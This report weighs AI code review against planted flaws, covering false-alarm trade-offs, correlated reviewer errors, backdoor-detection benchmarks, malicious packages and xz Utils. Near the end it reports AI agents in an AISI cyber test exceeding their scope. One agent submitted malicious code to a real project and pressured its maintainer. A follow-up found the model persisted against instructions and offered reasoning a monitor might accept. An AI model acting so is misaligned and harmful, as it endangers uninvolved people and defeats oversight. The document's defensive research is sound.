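The real rate could be higher or lower than the assumed 1%. Anthropic's figures are an average of 0.5 findings per small change, with under 1% of findings incorrect, which would mean false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of small changes. OpenAI's figures allow for a much higher rate. If each pull request with comments had just one, about 19% of all agent-written pull requests would have a comment that nobody acted on. Many of those comments were presumably correct but minor. If they were all false alarms, the company in the example would have about 19,000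 to check.

The example also treats the alarms as separate from the reviewer's other comments. In practice they would be mixed in with thousands of comments on accidental bugs. This isn't always a problem, because fixing a planted flaw removes it even if the person fixing it thinks it's an ordinary bug.

### What a stricter threshold costs

The company could tell its reviewer to report a problem only when it is more certain. The next table shows what might happen, using invented trade-offs. The fall in recall from 80% to 50% is about what Yang and colleagues found for bugs caught in review when they counted only Opus 5's top comment instead of its top five.

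| Threshold | Recall | Clean changes flagged | Planted flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 9 | 5,000 |
| Original | 80% | 1% | 8 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 100 |
| Very strict | 20% | 0.01% | 2 | 10 |

If each false alarm takes half an hour to dismiss, moving from the original threshold to the strict one saves 450 hours and lets three more planted flaws through. That is worthwhile only if a planted flaw does less damage, on average, than the cost of 150 hours of work, which is almost certainly not true of a flaw in a payment system. Moving to the loose threshold would add 2,000 hours of work to catch one more flaw, which is harder to justify for most programs.

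This assumes that people check every alarm properly. Suppose the company has time to check only about 100. At the original threshold, checking 100 of the 1,008 alarms at random would catch fewer than one planted flaw on average. At the strict threshold, people could check nearly all the alarms and catch about five. So OpenAI's preference for precision can be right even for very serious flaws, if people have too little time to check most of the alarms.

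Ranking the alarms helps because people can start with the most serious ones and stop when they run out of time. Yang and colleagues found that asking an agent to report more findings and then rank them improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Having several agents work together improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

A good verification step can do better than a stricter threshold. Suppose it removes 90% of false alarms and wrongly discards 5% of correct reports. The company would have about 100 false alarms, as with the strict threshold, but would catch 7.6 planted flaws on average instead of five. The step is less useful if the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

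The reviews may cost more than the false alarms. At $15 to $25 each, 100,000 reviews cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million, or roughly $190,000 to $310,000 for each of the eight planted flaws caught. At $2.97 each, they would cost $297,000. Dismissing 1,000 false alarms takes 500 hours, or $50,000 if an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. A company would hardly pay for AI review just to catch planted flaws, but catching accidental bugs may well save enough to cover the cost.

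An alarm also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Authors usually handle the comments on their own pull requests, which makes sense for accidental bugs, but an author who planted a flaw has a motive to dismiss the comment. By default, Anthropic's product doesn't block merging a change with open findings, though Wang says the Claude Code team does block it. For serious findings, a team could also require someone other than the author to decide whether the alarm is false.

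## Why several reviewers can miss the same flaw

A team whose reviewer misses too many flaws can add more reviewers. If each reviewer misses 40% of flaws, and one missing a flaw doesn't make the others any more likely to miss it, then two reviewers will both miss only 16% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4) and five will all miss about 1%. But a flaw that got past one reviewer is probably harder to spot than most, so the next reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

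### The mathematics of a second reviewer

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The hope was that different teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee proved that even versions written in isolation don't fail independently if some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that the same mathematics applies to looking for flaws in a single program.

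Let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular flaw, which is low for obvious flaws and high for subtle ones. Suppose two reviewers are equally good and, on any given flaw, one's luck doesn't affect the other's. The chance that both miss it is θ². Averaged over all flaws, this comes to

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance of θ is its average squared distance from its mean, so it measures how much flaws differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every flaw is equally hard. Otherwise, two such reviewers both miss a flaw more often than they would if their misses were independent.

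Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each flaw in the easy half and a 70% chance of missing each flaw in the hard half. The average miss rate is 40%. Both values of θ, the miss rate for a given flaw, are 0.3 from that average, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. Two such reviewers both miss 0.4² + 0.09, or 25%, of all flaws. They both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 49% of the hard ones.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, average flaw | All miss, hard half |
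|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 49% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

For accidental flaws, the average matters, but an attacker would choose from the hard half. A planted flaw then has a 49% chance of getting past two reviewers, about three times what a team would expect if it assumed that reviewers miss flaws independently. With five reviewers, the chance is about 16 times what the team would expect.

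Even these figures may be too optimistic. A 70% miss rate could mean that a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each hard flaw, or that it always notices 30% of them and never notices the rest. In the second case, the other 70% would get past any number of copies of that reviewer. The same problem breaks Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee, which requires every flaw to have some chance of being found.

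Littlewood and colleagues also considered two different methods of looking for flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance. The covariance is positive if both methods tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if the flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second reviewer is a testing tool with the opposite strengths, which misses 70% of the flaws in the first half and 10% of those in the second. Its average is still 40%, but the covariance is −0.09, so both miss only 7% of flaws, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. The rate is 7% in each half, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

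A team can't easily put its own numbers into these formulas, because it would have to know how often its reviewers miss each kind of flaw. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls Eckhardt and Lee's model essentially conceptual for this reason.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

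Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. In the preliminary analysis, every shared mistake appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of this sort of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

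Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did several of his former students. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which the teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and only one pair of those faults was identical.

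In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults but hadn't measured how often programs failed together, which matters because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification had dictated so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. Their most convincing point was that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

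Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, partly because their claim was narrow. They concluded that independence failed for this one problem, and never said that extra versions were useless. According to the reply, groups of three of their programs failed about 40 times per million inputs on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million inputs.

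*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Models from different companies, writing in different languages, made the same mistakes. The most common mistake was computing the wrong circle when checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

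Majority voting among three of the AI programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain probably came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting can correct a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that most of the voters share.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share mistakes on many other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often.

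Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong tend to have one especially tempting wrong answer. Still, the finding suggests that adding a second model could help less as models improve.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about as much as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

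A model that checks its own work is the extreme case. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A code reviewer could similarly accept flaws that it would have introduced itself, which is a reason for caution about arrangements like OpenAI's, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code.

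Models may also be biased in how they judge different authors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Crupi and colleagues that AI judges underestimate how often human-written code is correct. Hiding who wrote the code might reduce such a bias if the style didn't reveal the author, but it wouldn't help when the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake.

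Starting the review in a new session doesn't seem to help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five errors inserted for the test. Claude did about equally well whether it reviewed the work in the original conversation or in a new one. Reviewing the work a second time in the same conversation made the results worse.

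### Does mixing models help?

Song also compared pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the 150 errors in the best run and 30.0% in the worst. A review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% in the best run and 44.7% in the worst.

GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. In the 29 pieces of work with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

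The mixed pair's misses were also correlated. In the best run, Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 35.9% of the errors, but both missed 43.3%. The gap of 7.4 percentage points is the covariance in the formula for two different methods, and it is positive, so the two models tended to struggle with the same errors. The test was small, though, and only a third of it was code. The material was in Korean, and a program did the scoring without anyone checking its accuracy by hand.

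*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only code. It gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review and correct both models' programs without running them. The table shows the share of programs that worked.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
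| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse, fixing three and breaking 13. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs considerably, so a reviewer can be useful even when it is the same model as the writer. In this test, the reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it differed from the writer.

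Results for security flaws conflict. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that models often missed vulnerable code that another model recognised, which is a reason to combine them. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models mostly repaired the same real vulnerabilities, so combining them would add little. The second result is less relevant here, since a model can recognise a flaw it can't fix. *CyberDual* (2026) found that AI reviewers looking for planted flaws shared blind spots in some cases and missed mostly different flaws in others. Under 3% of the planted flaws got past every review.

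The kind of flaw may explain some of this variation. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five ordinary bugs in every run. But for bugs that could be recognised only with knowledge from outside the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. Using four models from three families didn't remove the problem. For example, a reviewer who hasn't been told that a company must delete customer records after 30 days won't see a flaw in a program that keeps them for 60. A second model with the same files will miss it for the same reason. A written specification or a colleague who knows the rule could supply the missing information.

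### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, also worked on the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. The paper appeared in June and relies on existing evidence.

Teams review code to find defects, keep its style consistent, spread knowledge and stay aware of one another's work. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus argues that agents can serve all four purposes faster and more cheaply. An agent can consult the full file, its tests and its history at once, and can try out a fix instead of only suggesting one.

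Monperrus calls the usual compromise of having agents write the code and people review it a dead end. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors are hard to spot by reading, so people approve them because they look right and pass the tests. Agents also write more code than people have time to review. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code where a named person must be accountable.

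The criticism of human review is largely fair. Human reviewers miss many flaws, and Yu and colleagues found signs that people grow less careful with agents' work over time. But the weakness of human review doesn't prove that agents can replace it. Monperrus concedes that an agent may silently approve a defect unlike anything in its training, and that a reviewing agent may share blind spots with a writing agent from the same model family.

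Monperrus's main remedy for missed defects is to run several independent agents, perhaps with different models and prompts, "requiring consensus before sign-off". The recommended remedy for shared blind spots is to use advanced models that specialise in security.

A lot depends on what consensus means. Suppose three reviewers have the miss rates from the earlier example, and each independently flags 1% of clean changes by mistake.

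| Rule for blocking a change | Easy flaws let through | Hard flaws let through | False alarms per 100,000 clean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer raises an alarm | 10% | 70% | 1,000 |
| Any of three raises an alarm | 0.1% | 34.3% | 2,970 |
| At least two of three raise an alarm | 2.8% | 78.4% | 30 |

Majority voting lets hard flaws through more often than a single reviewer does, because most reviewers miss them and outvote the one that notices. Real models can show a similar effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

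Monperrus presumably means that every agent must approve a change, so any one of them can block it. This is the right rule for catching planted flaws, but it can produce far too many false alarms. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a group of agents that each looked for a different kind of problem. When one agent's alarm was enough, the group flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable code and 85.0% of the safe code, so an alarm was useless as evidence of a flaw. Weighted voting lowered the figures to 37.7% and 35.3%, which made an alarm hardly more informative.

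Merging several AI reviews looks more promising. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test by Zeng and colleagues on 1,000 pull requests, in which merging raised a combined score for recall and precision by up to 44%.

Giving agents different evidence may be more useful than giving them different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voted on risky proposals. They approved 62.9% when they all read the same evidence and 22.9% when they had independent sources. For code, one agent might read the change while another tests the finished program against the specification without seeing the code.

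Human reviewers also add variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That result is about forecasting, but Yang and colleagues' test of code review points the same way. Claude Opus 5's top five comments missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and about 36% of those the humans had missed. So the model and the people had trouble with some of the same bugs, but the people still caught many that the model didn't.

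Monperrus could reply that a second agent might catch most of that 20%, and much more cheaply than a person could. That may be true, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the bugs that people catch would get past a panel of current agents. Without that figure, it is too early to say that human review is redundant, even for accidental bugs.

Running several agents is still a good idea, because even correlated reviewers catch more together than one does alone, provided that a single well-founded objection can block the change. But the chance that they all miss a flaw is higher than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest, and the gap is largest for the flaws an attacker would choose.

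A planted flaw can be in a change that looks routine, so a team that adopts Monperrus's proposal could also have a person review a random sample of routine changes without seeing the agents' comments. This would give the team some idea of what its agents all miss.

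## Flaws planted on purpose, in tests and in real attempts

To measure how well reviewers catch planted flaws, researchers have to plant some or collect malicious code from real attackers. In these tests, AI systems have found anywhere from almost none of the flaws to nearly all of them. A few real attempts are also publicly documented, including one in July 2026 by an AI agent.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

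Programs usually run as machine code, which a compiler produces from the source text. Compiling strips out most of the names and structure that make code readable. Someone may still need to check the compiled version, because the supplier may keep the source private or an attacker may have replaced the finished program with another. Attackers did this to the text editor Notepad++, and reviewing the source would not have protected the people who downloaded the infected version.

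In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (February 2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues present BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs. They added backdoors by hand to four open-source server programs and compiled the results. The agents then examined the compiled programs with standard tools that translate machine code into something closer to source code. In most tasks, an agent had to locate the function that contained the backdoor, so correctly guessing that there was one wasn't enough.

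The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3 Pro found 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. On clean programs, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues would want that figure below 0.001% before relying on such a tool, since nearly all software is clean.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and looked at the suspicious command, but assumed it was a normal feature and didn't check where the command came from. In another, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail a backdoor in how a server read its start-up options, but the source code contained no such backdoor.

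Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the test's results page, covers 26 models, and the top score is still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has matched Claude Opus 4.6's score, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting is more useful than either because it found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Without that setting, it found only 9%, so a team could badly misjudge a model by testing it at the wrong setting. The leading scores all belong to models from February 2026 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

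The absence of false alarms is not conclusive, because the test has only eight tasks with clean programs. If the model tried each one three times and its actual false alarm rate were 10%, it would still raise no false alarms about 8% of the time.

### Trying again

Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* breaks down Claude Opus 4.6's results by task, with about three attempts at each. Of the 19 tasks that involved a backdoor, the model succeeded every time in four, sometimes in nine and never in six. The table compares its misses with those expected if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

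| Number of attempts | All miss, if independent | All miss, in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 35% |
| 3 | 13% | 32% |

Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics predicts this pattern when some flaws are harder to find than others. A second attempt found many of the backdoors that the first missed, but a third added little. One of the six complete failures was probably technical, because the attempts cost nothing and ended within a minute. Without that task, all three attempts would still have missed 28% of the backdoors, against an expected 11%.

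The false alarms were just as uneven, with five of the model's six coming from the same program, a server for remote logins. A team that scanned that program every week would probably start to ignore the alarms, including any real ones.

An attempt took 45 minutes on average and cost about $4.30. That is cheap for a program that thousands of people will install, but a company probably wouldn't want to run one after every small change.

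### Flaws planted for a competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws on a larger scale for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched real open-source programs for the planted flaws and tried to repair them. Together, the systems found 54, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

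To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. False alarms therefore earned nothing, and nobody had to argue about whether a report was right. BinaryAudit had no such check on its agents' claims.

Seven systems together found the 54 flaws, so a team that used only one of them would have found fewer. The organisers also chose mostly the kinds of mistake that programmers make by accident. The competition is therefore good evidence that machines can find and repair ordinary flaws, and weaker evidence about backdoors.

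Researchers in AI control study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems work against their users. They have also tested reviewers on code with planted backdoors and found that review lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Malicious packages

A malicious package is a dependency that harms whoever installs it, for example by stealing passwords. Its code usually does the damage itself, whereas most planted flaws leave an opening for someone to use later. This should make malicious packages easier to recognise.

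Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models, most of them small or fairly old. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 when both are perfect, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones too.

An F1 of 0.40 can overstate how well a model would perform on a real registry. If the lowest-scoring model caught all ten malicious packages in the test, its score implies about 30 false alarms among the 93 safe packages, so a quarter of its alarms were correct. The test had about nine safe packages for every malicious one, but Ryan and colleagues estimate that Python's public registry has about 73. At that ratio, only about 4% of the model's alarms would be correct. By the same reasoning, about 86% of the best model's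 alarms would be correct.

Those figures are rough, because with ten malicious packages a single miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. The models were much worse at naming the specific malicious behaviours in a package, with an average F1 of 0.48. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to choose which packages a person should examine, and leaving that person to work out what each package does.

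*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of screening very cheap. The system first looks for operations that malicious code tends to need, such as running commands or sending data over a network. It then gives a language model only the code connected to each one. In tests on five programming languages, its average F1 was 93.1%.

Zhao and colleagues then scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories and found 564 previously unreported malicious ones, or about one in 213. The scan cost $338, or 60 cents for each malicious repository. In the earlier example of ten planted flaws in 100,000 changes, even the cheapest AI reviews cost about $37,000 for each flaw caught. The scan cost less per find partly because malicious repositories are far more common than planted flaws in that example, and partly because MalTotal's model reads only a small part of each repository.

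Reading less code means giving up some coverage. A system that starts from suspicious operations is well suited to finding code that steals passwords, but it isn't designed to detect a web page that fails to check who is requesting an invoice. That flaw is just as serious if someone left the check out on purpose.

### Why these tests may mislead

BinaryAudit told its agents to look for backdoors. Ordinary reviewers don't get that hint, and participants in experiments by Braz and colleagues did much better when the researchers asked them to focus on security. An AI reviewer with general instructions may similarly miss a flaw that it would find if told to look for one. But telling a reviewer what to expect may also produce more false alarms, so this kind of test could make a tool look worse than it would be in daily use.

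Planted flaws in a test may also differ from the ones real attackers use. Grabowski and colleagues say their backdoors weren't particularly sophisticated and that a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. A collection of real malicious packages avoids this problem, but it contains only packages that somebody caught, so a test based on it won't include any kind that has fooled everyone so far.

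Ryan and colleagues chose short safe packages, of 20 to 260 lines, partly to match the size of the malicious ones and fit within the models' limits. Packages in the collection they drew from averaged 134,148 lines, though a few very large ones account for much of that. They found that longer packages were harder for the models to analyse, so their results may be too optimistic for large programs.

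In the pilot study for *MalTotal*, a model missed only 0.5% of malicious samples when it saw just the relevant lines. People who already knew where the malicious code was had picked out those lines by hand. When the model received whole repositories, a quarter were too long to process, and it missed 4.1% of the rest.

The most serious limitation is that a fixed set of flaws doesn't adapt to the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors in BinaryAudit on average, but 0% in six of the tasks. An attacker who had some idea of a reviewer's weaknesses would face a detection rate closer to 0%. Grabowski and colleagues expect criminals to adjust their malware to get past public models, and think defenders will need private ones. They have published BinaryAudit's tasks, so others can check the results, but future models may learn the answers in training.

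These problems don't all bias the results in the same direction. For instance, the agents in BinaryAudit had no source code, while someone reviewing a pull request can read the source and ask the author about it. The rate for code review could therefore be higher or lower than 49%. The tests are more useful for comparing tools under the same conditions, or for finding a kind of flaw that a tool reliably misses.

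A company could get a more relevant figure by occasionally adding test flaws to ordinary pull requests without telling the reviewers, and making sure the flaws are never merged. It would have to keep changing the flaws, and still couldn't be sure they resembled a real attacker's.

### xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database, announced that recent releases of xz Utils contained a backdoor.

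In *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz/liblzma*, Tanna (2024) checked the xz project's review record with Scorecard, an automated tool that rates the security practices of open-source projects. Tanna found no review for 29 of the last 30 sets of changes, and the project's settings didn't require any. The person who planted the backdoor had become a maintainer and could add changes without anyone else's approval.

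A second reader would have had a chance of noticing something in xz Utils. But its lack of review didn't make it stand out, since Imtiaz and Williams had found so little review in popular packages. A poor review record can show where a planted flaw would face little scrutiny, but so many projects have one that it hardly helps identify which project an attacker has chosen.

Freund "accidentally found a security issue while benchmarking postgres changes", according to the announcement, and had not been reviewing xz Utils. Remote logins on a test machine were slower than they should have been, and Freund traced the delay to the compression library.

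By then the backdoor had been in released versions for about five weeks, but it had mainly reached test and fast-moving versions of Linux. Most servers run versions that adopt new releases months later, so Freund had time to find the backdoor before it could reach them.

The attacker got completely past the project's own defences and still failed. This is encouraging, but the discovery depended on one person's curiosity about a small delay. People also hear only about the planted flaws that somebody finds, so this success can't show how many others remain.

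### An AI agent's pull request

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. Some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
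| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and pressured the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

The test conditions were unusual, so nine runs out of 43 is no guide to how often the model would do this in ordinary use. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where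 they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

The maintainer's refusal helped limit the damage, as did a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

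Review had a better chance here than in the xz Utils case because the agent was an outsider and couldn't merge its own change. An AI attacker may also be easier to catch in one respect, because whoever operates it can watch its network traffic and shut it down, which nobody can do with a human stranger who submits a pull request. AISI had only general security monitoring at the time, but it is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

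### What the October follow-up found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether the agent had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. They replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the real internet. Before each replay, they edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

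Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 attempts. Yet with the same notes, its answer to a direct question was usually that an attack would harm a real person. So asking a model whether an action is acceptable may be a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

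Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a hacking challenge to solve and could try to attack people outside the challenge, such as the maintainers of open-source software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
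|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models at 0% aren't equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89%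 of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The follow-up also matters for monitoring agents, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might accept them. Järviniemi and colleagues say that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic. A code reviewer is in a better position, because the code is malicious whether or not its author believes the people who will run it are real.

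### After the merge

Code review is one chance to catch a planted flaw, and a flaw that gets through has to stay hidden for as long as the attacker wants to use it. Let r be the chance that review catches the flaw and h the chance that someone detects it in any given week after the merge, whether through a security alert, a suspicious user or a slow login. If the attacker needs the flaw to last w weeks, the chance of success is

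(1 − r) × (1 − h)^w

In the next table, as in earlier examples, review catches 18% of planted flaws at the weak level and 72% at the strong level. The weekly chances of later detection, 1% for weak detection and 5% for strong, are invented.

| Time the attacker needs | Both weak | Strong review only | Strong later detection only | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 28% | 78% | 27% |
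| 10 weeks | 74% | 25% | 49% | 17% |
| 1 year | 49% | 17% | 6% | 2% |

Review provides nearly all of the protection against an attacker who needs only a week. Detection after the merge can matter more when the attacker needs a year, because even a 5% chance of detection each week adds up over that time.

Both kinds of attacker exist. Ryan and colleagues mention a March 2026 attack on litellm, a Python package that people downloaded 3 million times in one day. The malicious version stole passwords and other credentials. The attack affected an estimated 40,000 downloads, which is about 20 minutes' worth at 3 million a day. Whoever planted the xz Utils backdoor, by contrast, needed it to last for months, until the widely used versions of Linux adopted it.

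Users can make quick attacks harder by waiting before they install new releases. If they wait four weeks, an attacker who needs one week of use must stay hidden for five. With weak review and strong later detection, this lowers the attacker's chance of success from 78% to 63%. The benefit depends on somebody else installing the release early and noticing a problem, as Freund did. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so it makes sense to exempt urgent security fixes.

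The formula assumes that the weekly chance of detection is constant and unrelated to how well the flaw got through review, and neither assumption is quite true. An attacker skilled enough to get past reviewers is probably also better than average at avoiding attention afterwards. The chance of detection should also rise when the attacker starts to use the flaw, because an intrusion can leave traces that monitoring may pick up. Until then there are no such traces, so finding the flaw depends on someone noticing a side effect or re-examining the code.

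## Searching whole codebases by machine and repairing what is found

Few projects could ever afford to have experts reread all their old code. AI agents can now search thousands of files in parallel, so a defender who can examine everything might no longer be at a disadvantage against an attacker who needs only one flaw. The largest public test of this idea so far has been on web browsers, where finding flaws has become easier much faster than repairing them has.

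### The Firefox record

Anthropic chose Mozilla's Firefox as a hard test because people had already searched its code thoroughly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web pages' programs. It reported a flaw after 20 minutes. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked and submitted the flaw, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash first.

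Over two weeks, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. The reports covered 22 security flaws, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. That was almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

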